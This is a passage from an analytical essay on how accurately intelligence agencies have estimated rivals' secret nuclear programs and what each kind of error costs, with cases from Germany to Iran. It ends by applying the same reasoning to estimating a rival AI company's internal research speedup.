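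Bollfrass counted Cold War estimates and got nearly the opposite result. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European services he studied were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, he writes, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. His short article does not list the estimates, so readers cannot check how he classified the difficult cases.

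Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery counts each country once to get nine out of 16, while Bollfrass gives a percentage of estimates. If analysts described a country's reactors accurately in nineteen reports and then, in a twentieth, forecast a bomb ten years too early, Montgomery could reasonably record an overestimate and Bollfrass could reasonably record 95 percent accuracy.

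The choice of countries also matters, because Montgomery and Mount started with states thought to have sought nuclear weapons. Analysts can exaggerate such a state's progress, but they cannot wrongly accuse it of wanting a bomb. That false accusation was the most common error in the estimates of 1957 and 1958.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass's detailed comparison of American, British and West German intelligence work on India and Argentina, found that clear overestimates were a minority. It also shows why forecasts of how fast a program could move are hard to score. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts wrote that India could produce about a dozen weapons by 1970. India had no such arsenal for another two decades, but it did not try to build one in the 1960s, so nobody can say how long it would have taken.

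Of these studies, Montgomery and Mount's comes closest to measuring judgments of progress. However, it covers only 16 countries, and sorting them into overestimates, underestimates and correct estimates does not show how many years a typical forecast was off by. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for this.

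### Larger samples on other subjects

Researchers who want more cases have to look beyond nuclear weapons. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of even odds, and the average Brier score was 0.074.

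The Canadian analysts were too cautious, if anything. Events they considered likely to happen did so more often than they had forecast, and events they considered unlikely did so less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same combination of accuracy and underconfidence in another 2,013 forecasts, which analysts had expressed in words.

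These results are impressive, but the forecasts in the first study covered no more than about a year, and many concerned events anyone could observe, such as a war. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of their main results, though including them with partial scores made the average only slightly worse. A forecast of how fast a rival's secret program would move in the next year would probably have been in that fifth.

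*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* surveyed nearly 2,000 security officials and found severe overconfidence instead. The average official had a Brier score of 0.280, so most would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question. In an experiment on question wording, half of the officials estimated, for example, the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 pairs.

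People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If this habit carries over into intelligence work, an agency will tend to overestimate a rival's program if it keeps asking whether the rival has restarted it, and to underestimate the program if it keeps asking whether the rival has given up. But the evidence for this habit comes from quick survey answers, which are a weak guide to how a team with satellite photographs, informants and several months would judge a secret program.

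The Canadian analysts and the surveyed officials did different work, which may be why they were biased in opposite directions. It is not safe to assume that a group of analysts is overconfident without checking its record.

### Exchanging one error for the other

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". Critics blame an agency for missing a threat, so the agency starts issuing warnings on weaker evidence. This leads to false alarms. Other critics then blame the agency for those, and it becomes more reluctant to warn until it misses something again.

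They explain the cycle with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how much evidence the observer wants before raising an alarm. Suppose 50 of 100 countries have a secret program, and analysts give every country a suspicion score. The scores average 0 for countries without a program and 1.5 for countries with one. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap.

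If the analysts raise the alarm at any score above 1.5, they find 25 of the 50 programs and accuse about 3 innocent countries. After a scandal over a program they missed, they lower the threshold to 0.5. They now find about 42 programs but accuse about 15 innocent countries, because they are no better at telling guilty countries from innocent ones.

Better evidence would move the two groups of scores further apart. If guilty countries averaged 2.5 and the analysts set the threshold at 1.25, the analysts would find about 45 programs and accuse only about 5 innocent countries. Missed programs and false accusations would both be rarer than after the scandal.

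Tetlock and Mellers admit their curves are speculative, because nobody knows how well intelligence agencies can tell such cases apart. Miller's numbers allow a rough check for one period. In 1957 and 1958, American analysts correctly identified 14 of the 18 cases in which a country did seek nuclear weapons, or 78 percent. They also wrongly suspected 18 of the other 25, or 72 percent, so they could barely tell the two groups apart. From 1960 to 1966, they identified 43 of 56 real cases, or 77 percent, and wrongly suspected only 8 of the 100 others. If they had only become more reluctant to raise the alarm, they would have missed a larger share of the real cases. That share barely changed, so they must have got better at telling countries apart.

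In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that agencies train analysts to guard against overconfidence without first checking whether they are overconfident. They hypothesize that such warnings may make analysts underconfident.

The evidence so far suggests that the effect of a warning against overconfidence depends on who receives it. In the survey of officials, some participants spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too sure of themselves. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The same warning would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse, because those forecasts were not extreme enough. When Mandel and Barnes made them more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to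 90 percent, the average gap between the stated probabilities and what happened fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2001

The best-known example of overcorrection is Iraq, whose nuclear program the agencies underestimated in 1990 and overestimated in 2002. The WMD Commission partly accepted that the first error led to the second, writing that the size of the earlier mistake had shaken the analysts and left them determined not to repeat it. The hidden weapons work revealed in 1995, after Hussein Kamel's defection, also made them warier of underestimating Iraq.

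Kenneth Pollack, who had analyzed Iraq for the CIA and later worked at the White House, described a meeting with nearly twenty former UN weapons inspectors in "Spies, Lies, and Weapons", a 2004 article in *The Atlantic*. At the meeting, which he attended in Washington in the spring of 2002, someone asked whether anybody doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant. Nobody did, and three people thought it also had a secret plant for calutrons, a technology that everyone had overlooked before 1991.

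The estimates of the 1990s fit this explanation less well. If the shock of 1991 had led analysts to assume the worst, they should have overestimated Iraq's nuclear progress from then on. But through the 1990s American agencies reported no firm evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years from a restart to make enough material for a bomb, which was not alarmist, given that Iraq had tried for about ten years before 1991 without succeeding.

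The agencies barely changed their view of the pace even in October 2002. In the NIE they named 2007 to 2009, which is five to seven years from that date. They did change their view on whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, because of the aluminum tubes and other evidence that reached them from 2001 on.

The agencies also disagreed in ways that their shared history cannot explain. The State Department's intelligence bureau had suffered the same embarrassment as the CIA, yet it rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The IAEA had more to be embarrassed about than either, since its own inspectors had missed the calutron work at Tuwaitha. Its inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the following March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that the program had been revived.

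Other governments made the same mistake as the United States. According to Pollack, Germany's intelligence service had the bleakest view, thinking Iraq might be able to build a nuclear weapon within three years, while British, Israeli, Russian, Chinese and French views were similar to the American one. If services with different histories all erred, the main cause of the error cannot be that the United States was reacting to its own earlier failure.

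However, their histories were too similar to support this argument. None of these services had found the calutrons before the Gulf War, and Britain, like the United States, received Curveball's reports. The Butler committee, which reviewed British intelligence on Iraq in 2004, found that assessments tended to be colored by "over-reaction to previous errors". The British case is therefore as much evidence for overcorrection as against it.

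The threshold in signal detection theory may explain why the overestimate came a decade after the failure that supposedly caused it. The surprises of 1991 and 1995 may have lowered analysts' threshold, the amount of evidence they needed to conclude that Iraq had restarted its weapons programs. This mattered little while UN inspectors were in the country and there was little suspicious evidence to interpret. When ambiguous evidence began to arrive after the inspectors left in December 1998, analysts needed less of it to be convinced and had lost their best means of checking it.

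The overcorrection account is hard to test against a simpler one, in which the evidence would have misled analysts whatever their past errors. The attacks of 11 September 2001 make the test harder, because they were another missed threat and came shortly before the agencies raised their chemical weapons estimate. Overcorrection probably influenced the Iraq analysts, but it cannot explain their beliefs about the tubes.

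### Bombers and missiles after 1949

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a second possible case. Within a year, American analysts had gone from underestimating the Soviet nuclear program to overestimating the number of bombs it would produce. They then overestimated the aircraft and missiles that would carry the bombs.

The bomber scare began in the mid-1950s. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviets flew ten of their new long-range bombers past the crowd. The same ten then appear to have circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. By 1956, American analysts projected that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 long-range bombers by about 1960.

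In October 1957 the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, with a rocket they had designed as an intercontinental missile. American analysts wrote in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 10 such missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

| Weapon | American forecast | Soviet force |
|---|---|---|
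| Long-range bombers | Up to about 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four launchers ready in September 1961 |

Both errors ended when the Americans could see what the Soviets had. From July 1956, U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet airfields showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. Satellites began to photograph Soviet missile sites in August 1960, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high, but by much less than before.

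People determined not to be surprised again would tend to err in this direction, but there are other good explanations for these errors. The Soviets were trying to look stronger than they were, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, usually gave higher figures for Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. All three services had been equally surprised in 1949, so the memory of that surprise can't explain why their figures differed.

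The forecasts also assumed that the Soviets would build about as many weapons as they could. But Khrushchev decided to deploy only a few of the first missiles, which were huge and clumsy, and wait for better ones. The analysts may have been roughly right about how much Soviet factories could produce.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that for much of the 1960s American forecasts had erred the other way, predicting too few Soviet missiles. By then satellite photographs had largely solved the problem of counting existing missile silos, but forecasts of how fast the force would grow depended on the Soviet government's plans, which photographs could not show.

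A smaller case offers more direct evidence of overcorrection. In August 1972 American analysts gave roughly even odds that India would test a nuclear device within several years. They then turned to other subjects and gave no warning of the test in May 1974. By October they thought India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons and might already have started. India did not begin turning its device into a usable weapon in the 1970s, and it did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

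In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass attributes this overestimate partly to analysts compensating for the test they had missed. He also blames simple extrapolation from the test and a belief that India was in an arms race with China and Pakistan. Some upward revision was reasonable, because a country that has exploded a nuclear device is more likely to want weapons than one that has not. Analysts do not seem to have overreacted in the same way about other countries. Miller scored a general American estimate of nuclear proliferation from the same year and found 89 percent of its judgments correct.

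### When feedback corrects and when it overshoots

So overcorrection happens, but not always. After 1958, American analysts cut their false alarms about nuclear intentions without missing a larger share of the real cases. After 1949, 1974 and 1991, they went from an underestimate to an overestimate, though causes other than overcorrection contributed each time.

One difference is how much the analysts could learn about the target afterwards. The agencies sought more information about the countries they had misjudged in the 1950s, and most of those countries were open enough for them to get it. After 1949 the Americans could see almost nothing of Soviet bases and factories until the U-2 flights began. The estimates on Iraq were most wrong after the inspectors had left. An agency that has just been embarrassed and has no new evidence can change little except how readily it warns of a threat.

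It also matters whether both kinds of error come to light. Everyone finds out when analysts clear a country that later tests a bomb, but mistaken suspicion of a country that has no program can last for years, as it did with Iraq. Analysts who hear only about their underestimates will correct only for those. The false alarms of the 1950s were easier to recognize because the governments concerned were mostly friendly and had little to hide.

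Feedback works better when it covers many judgments. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. It found that holding people responsible for outcomes had benefits over the longer run, although earlier research had suggested that doing so makes their judgment worse. In a tournament, forecasters can see over many questions whether they lean too far one way. Analysts who miss a single program learn only that they were wrong once, and they may respond by changing a habit that had served them well elsewhere.

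Forecasts of a secret program's pace seldom get this kind of feedback. There are few such forecasts, it may take years to learn whether one was right, and a war or a change of policy may make it impossible to find out. Even a clear answer may not help with the next forecast. After August 1949 the CIA knew how wrong its date for the Soviet bomb had been, but it next had to estimate how many bombs, bombers and missiles the Soviets would build, which required different evidence.

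## What does each kind of error cost?

An agency with weak evidence can miss fewer programs only by accusing more innocent countries. The governments that read its estimates face a similar trade-off when they decide whether to act. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### How likely must a program be before a government acts?

Suppose a government is considering an air strike on a suspected weapons plant. Its costs, in arbitrary units, might look like this:

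| | The program exists | There is no program |
|---|---|---|
| The government strikes | 1 | 1 |
| The government does nothing | 10 | 0 |

The strike causes a loss of 1 whether or not the program exists, and it would completely prevent the loss of 10 that a real program would cause. The added loss from acting against a program that doesn't exist is therefore F = 1 − 0 = 1, and the added loss from failing to act against a real one is M = 10 − 1 = 9.

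If *p* is the probability that the program exists, striking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)F, and doing nothing has an expected loss of *p*M. Striking has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 10 percent when M is nine times F, as here, and 50 percent when F and M are equal. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of a program should therefore strike in the first case and hold back in the second.

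The threshold also depends on how well the strike would work. If it would prevent only half of the harm, striking a real program would still leave a total cost of 6, so M would fall to 4 and the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If it would prevent only a fifth of the harm, M would fall to 1 and the threshold would be 50 percent. Leaders who argue for a strike by describing how terrible a rival's bomb would be also need to estimate how much of that harm the strike would prevent.

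Mistakenly sending inspectors does far less harm than mistakenly invading, so a probability high enough to justify inspections may be much too low to justify a war. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports Vice President Dick Cheney's view that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. A threshold of 1 percent is correct only if missing a real threat is 99 times as bad as acting on a false one. That ratio could be right for questioning a few scientists, but it is much harder to believe for a war.

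### Why the costs don't belong in the estimate

Analysts may raise their estimate to be safe because missing a program would be a disaster. If they think the probability is 5 percent but report 15, a government that strikes at 10 percent or more will strike when it should not. The government's threshold already allows for the greater harm of a miss, so raising the estimate counts that harm twice.

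An estimate also has many readers. Errors have different consequences for an official deciding whether to tighten export controls and a president deciding whether to go to war, so no single adjustment can suit both. Adjusting estimates also prevents anyone from checking later whether the analysts judge probabilities well, because the stated numbers are not what the analysts believed.

Cold War analysts often made this adjustment anyway. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff writes that American officials never directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. This was a question for policymakers, but analysts sometimes answered it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case. Analysts can still describe a worst case, as long as they say how likely they think it is.

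### Does an overestimate only buy too much insurance?

According to Garthoff, analysts thought this bias prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only make the country buy too much insurance. The comparison is attractive because a homeowner who overestimates the risk of fire overpays for a policy, which is better than losing an uninsured house.

But buying weapons, unlike buying fire insurance, may increase the danger by frightening a rival into buying more. Garthoff argues that analysts treated Soviet forces and intentions as fixed, when both depended partly on what the United States did. American estimates could therefore influence the threat they described.

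Soviet missile deployments offer some support for this. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then grew to about 1,450 by 1971. The United States had built a much larger force in the meantime. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, said in a September 1967 speech in San Francisco that the country would not have needed so many weapons if it had known Soviet plans better, and that the Soviet buildup was partly a reaction to the American one. The sequence alone doesn't prove him right, because the Soviets had also backed down over Cuba in 1962 and changed leaders in 1964, and either could have led them to want more missiles.

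In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter attacks the idea that overestimates drive a spiral of spending. A country that expects an overwhelming threat may decide that competing is pointless. McNamara himself opposed a large missile defense, arguing that the Soviets could easily overcome it. Underestimates can also encourage spending, and Wohlstetter thinks that in the early 1950s they made some ambitious American programs look more useful than they were. A spiral also can't go on forever. He mocks a 1958 study whose reasoning implied that the West might need half a million missiles, which would have cost more than the American national product.

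He also points out that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply after 1961, while the United States was underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy.

This is good evidence against an automatic spiral. But Garthoff's objection requires only that rivals sometimes react, and Wohlstetter accepts that they do, although he describes the reactions as slow and complicated. If a rival might react, the expected harm from its reaction belongs in F, so the threshold for buying weapons "just in case" is higher than the insurance argument suggests.

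### Wars against programs that may not exist

A government that suspects a secret program can also attack before the program succeeds. Political scientists often trace such preventive wars to a commitment problem. A country that will soon be much stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a country whose new strength comes from a military investment, such as a nuclear program, rather than from economic growth. The country chooses whether to invest, and the investment takes time to pay off. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the rival can threaten to attack before it pays off, so the country doesn't invest and there is no war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the threat of attack prevents the shift in power that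 would cause a commitment problem.

If a country can hide its investment in a weapon, it may hope to reveal the finished weapon when an attack would come too late to stop it. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

A much simpler game than theirs shows why some of these strikes hit innocent countries. Suppose the rival has no evidence, and M is nine times F. If the country never armed, the rival would never strike, so the country could safely arm. If it always armed, the rival would always strike, and the country would have wasted its money. Neither pattern can last, so each side has to be unpredictable. The country arms 10 percent of the time, the threshold at which the rival does equally well by striking or waiting. The rival strikes some of the time and, because it has no evidence, nine out of ten of its strikes hit a country that was not arming.

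More effective strikes would increase M and lower the threshold, so an even larger share of strikes would hit innocent countries. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely governments are to launch them against states that are not arming. Their example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, only partly fits their model. In the model, mistaken wars can happen even when analysts reason well, but the agencies made many mistakes with the evidence on Iraq.

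Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add time to the problem by modeling one state that works on a bomb while another watches imperfectly. Chance determines when the program advances and when the observer finds out. If the two cannot agree on a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent before attacking. It may wait too long and be surprised by a bomb, or attack because it wrongly believes one is near, so a sensible policy of waiting can lead to either error. Bas and Coe find that in real cases, the progress of nuclear programs and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most outcomes.

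They find that better monitoring may encourage countries to seek nuclear weapons. This can be consistent with Debs and Monteiro's finding that perfect monitoring prevents war, because improved monitoring can still be far from perfect. An observer who expects to be warned later may be more willing to leave an early program alone, which could make starting one more attractive. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that governments should judge such policies by their effect on each potential proliferator, since a measure that discourages one may encourage another.

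### The fear of a German bomb

The first overestimate of a rival's nuclear program helped create the American one. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who urged the United States to build a bomb were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were. The refugees feared that Germany was ahead. But German officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and continued the research on a small scale.

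The Alsos mission, an American team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far Germany's nuclear work had progressed. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They showed that Germany had no bomb and had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In April 1945 the mission found an experimental reactor that had never worked in a cave at Haigerloch, in southern Germany.

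By the threshold rule, the original decision looks sound despite the error. The American project cost about $2 billion, a huge sum at the time, but the Allies could have lost the war if only Germany had atomic bombs, so even a small chance of that justified the expense.

By late 1944 this reason for the project no longer applied. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left that December after learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. In his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

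So the overestimate better explains why the project began than why it continued. Without the fear of Germany, the United States would probably still have built a bomb, but later, because physicists in several countries already understood the principle. It might not have had one to use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

The project also provoked a reaction from the Soviet Union, rather than Germany. The Soviets had begun a small program during the war, and within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin turned it into a crash program. Americans who saw their bomb as insurance against Germany could easily have overlooked this consequence.

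### After the Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet bomb greatly changed American policy, but most of the changes would have happened even if the analysts had predicted the right date. Because of the error, the government had less time to prepare and had to make important decisions in a state of alarm.

One of these concerned the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build one. On 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted only a few minutes, Truman asked his own advisers whether the Soviets could build such a weapon. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

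An accurate forecast might have allowed a calmer debate, but it would not have removed the main argument for the hydrogen bomb, because Soviet physicists were already working on one. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. His account suggests that rivals don't always respond to restraint with restraint. The weapons physicist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited and caught up later, and Sakharov's account doesn't settle whether he was right.

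The surprise also contributed to NSC-68, an April 1950 report to Truman that called for massive military spending. Burr writes that the Soviets had kept their bomb secret partly to avoid provoking this kind of response. Even after Truman announced their test, they did not confirm it and tried to suggest that they had possessed the bomb since 1947.

By then American analysts were making the opposite error. NSC-68 cited an inflated CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and so treated 1954 as a year of great danger. It ignored the CIA's view that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. Garthoff writes that the CIA abandoned that view two months later under pressure from other agencies.

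These estimates probably had only a modest effect on spending. Truman did not approve the policy in NSC-68 until September 1950, after North Korea invaded the South. Military spending then more than tripled in three years. Garthoff also thinks policymakers' judgments of Soviet intentions mattered more than the CIA's analysis in this period.

The Korean War may have been partly a consequence of the Soviet bomb, since Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion. But that would not make the war a consequence of the American forecasting error, because Stalin would have had the bomb whatever date the Americans had forecast.

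### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Missing most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 did surprisingly little harm. Most of the nuclear sites were not on the coalition's target list when the war began, but according to FAS, the program was also less vulnerable to precision bombing than American planners had realized. Bombing alone would have left much of it intact even if all the sites had been on the list.

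A worse outcome was avoided because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which brought on the war, and because the ceasefire terms let inspectors search the country. Neither resulted from a correct estimate of the nuclear program. If Saddam had waited a few years before invading, he might have had a nuclear weapon when he did. The small harm from missing the program in 1991 is therefore a poor guide to the harm such errors usually do.

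The overestimate of 2002 was followed by a war, and its costs are much easier to see:

- Nearly 4,500 American service members died by the end of 2011, according to the Department of Defense.
- Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles deaths from media and official reports, had recorded between about 112,000 and 122,000 violent civilian deaths by March 2013.
- Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (2013), estimated about 405,000 deaths beyond what prewar death rates would have produced. They based this on a household survey, and their uncertainty range runs from 48,000 to 751,000.
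- Amy Belasco of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2014 that the United States had budgeted $815 billion for the war, not counting interest or most of the future cost of caring for veterans.

The last two death figures measure different things. Iraq Body Count includes only documented violent deaths of civilians, while the survey estimate also covers combatants and people who died because, for example, they could not reach a hospital.

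The intelligence error was probably necessary for the war in 2003, though it was not the only cause. Pillar's argument that the administration had already decided on war implies that a better estimate might not have stopped it. But Karl Rove, one of George W. Bush's closest advisers, wrote in his 2010 memoir that he doubted the war would have happened without the belief in Iraqi weapons, because Congress would probably not have authorized it. This admission is more persuasive because Rove had good reason to defend the war on other grounds. Both men could be right if the administration wanted a war for several reasons but needed the claim about weapons to win support for it. American decisions after the invasion, such as disbanding the Iraqi army, also added to the deaths.

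Even if the government accepted the estimate, continuing UN inspections was a better option than war or doing nothing. The inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and wanted more time. Rapid progress on a secret program would have been hard while they were searching the country, so waiting a few months would have done little harm even if a program had existed. In the rule, M was therefore much smaller when the alternative to war was more inspections than when it was doing nothing.

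The error also made later warnings less credible. According to American and British intelligence, the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin in August 2013. The British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action in principle and lost by 285 votes to 272. He told members that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. Other doubts about intervening in Syria also influenced the vote, so it is impossible to know how many members voted against action because of Iraq. UN inspectors confirmed the next month that someone had used sarin, though they had no mandate to say who.

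A false alarm may therefore make a later miss more likely, even if analysts learn from it, because their readers trust them less.

### Iran in 2025 and afterwards

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran after a public dispute about how close it was to a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told the Senate in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also said Iran had more enriched uranium than any country without nuclear weapons had ever had. In June President Donald Trump dismissed her testimony and said Iran was very close to a bomb. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could build one within months.

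Much of this dispute came from people measuring different things. Just before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so most of the work needed to enrich it to the usual weapons grade of about 90 percent was already done. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in May that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough weapon-grade uranium for its first device.

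Turning the uranium into a bomb would take longer. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, American agencies thought before the war that Iran could probably do both in three to six months. This estimate was conditional, like Britain's for India in 1965. Piotrowski (2026) reports in *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* the American view that Iran had decided not to renew its weapons work.

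Trump has since claimed that Iran was about two weeks from a nuclear weapon, according to *كانت على بعد أسبوعين*, an Egyptian news report from Sada El-Balad. Two weeks would be a defensible estimate for making the uranium, but the agencies estimated that a bomb would take far longer.

Someone could accept the agencies' estimate and still favor a strike. If Iran could build a bomb within months of deciding to, a government might miss the decision or learn of it too late. Bas and Coe's observer faces the same problem when it waits until a bomb seems imminent. The case for striking depends on the chance that Iran would decide to build a bomb, the chance of detecting the decision in time, and how much a strike would achieve.

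Early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program varied widely. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon spoke of a delay of up to two years. The Straits Times reports that by May 2026, the United States estimated Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a bomb. The estimate before the strikes was three to six months, so the implied delay is roughly half a year.

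The damage to the enrichment plants was much greater than this suggests. Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that the attacks had knocked out all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But Iran may still have the 60 percent uranium, and a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade. The IAEA calculates that the stock would be enough for 10 bombs.

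The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. After two months of war, the American estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to build one had not changed, perhaps because few large nuclear targets were left and American forces had concentrated on conventional ones. Iran had choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. A truce in April did not last. In September, Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported American assessments that Iran was determined to continue the war and saw the strait as a source of leverage.

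The attacks have also made Iran's program much harder to assess. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. As of 13 November 2026, they still had not seen it. The IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Inspectors have recently visited only one Iranian nuclear facility, the power station at Bushehr.

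The IAEA thinks that about half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. This doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any.

It is also unclear whether the strikes have made Iran's leaders more likely to want a bomb. In June 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that Western officials thought the risk of a secret Iranian weapons effort was higher than before the first strikes. If they are right, the strikes set back Iran's ability to build a bomb but made its leaders want one more. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what its leaders would have decided without the strikes, or what they have decided since.

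## What would an outsider have to estimate to judge a rival's internal AI speedup?

An outsider would have to estimate three things: how capable the rival company's unreleased AI systems are, how much of its research they do, and how much faster its research progresses as a result. The third is the internal speedup, but most of the available evidence concerns the first two. Arguments about a secret speedup can become confused when people are estimating different things. Much of the dispute over Iran in 2025 arose this way, because some people were estimating how soon it could enrich uranium and others how soon it could build a bomb.

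### From capability to use to pace

A company may own a very capable system and use it sparingly because its chips are busy serving customers, its staff don't trust the system yet, or its own safety rules limit its use. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined the model to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power that its researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, and most of the freed computing power went to other models. These figures cover training and experiments on the models, rather than their use as research assistants, but they show how quickly a company can cut back its work with its best system.

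Heavy use of AI may also bring little speedup. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for everything else, such as choosing the question, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project takes six weeks, a speedup of about 1.7. Even if the coding took no time, the other five weeks would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 2.

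Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate most of its research tasks and still be held up by one that only people can do, such as setting the overall direction. If AI then took over that task, progress might accelerate dramatically while measures of automation barely moved. So an outsider who has watched automation rise for years with little effect on the pace of research can't assume that further automation will also have little effect.

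Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, follows the whole chain for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. To convert this into research output, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

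Here *Y* is a researcher's total output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of all other work, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* was 0.5 and code increased eightfold while other work stayed the same, output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

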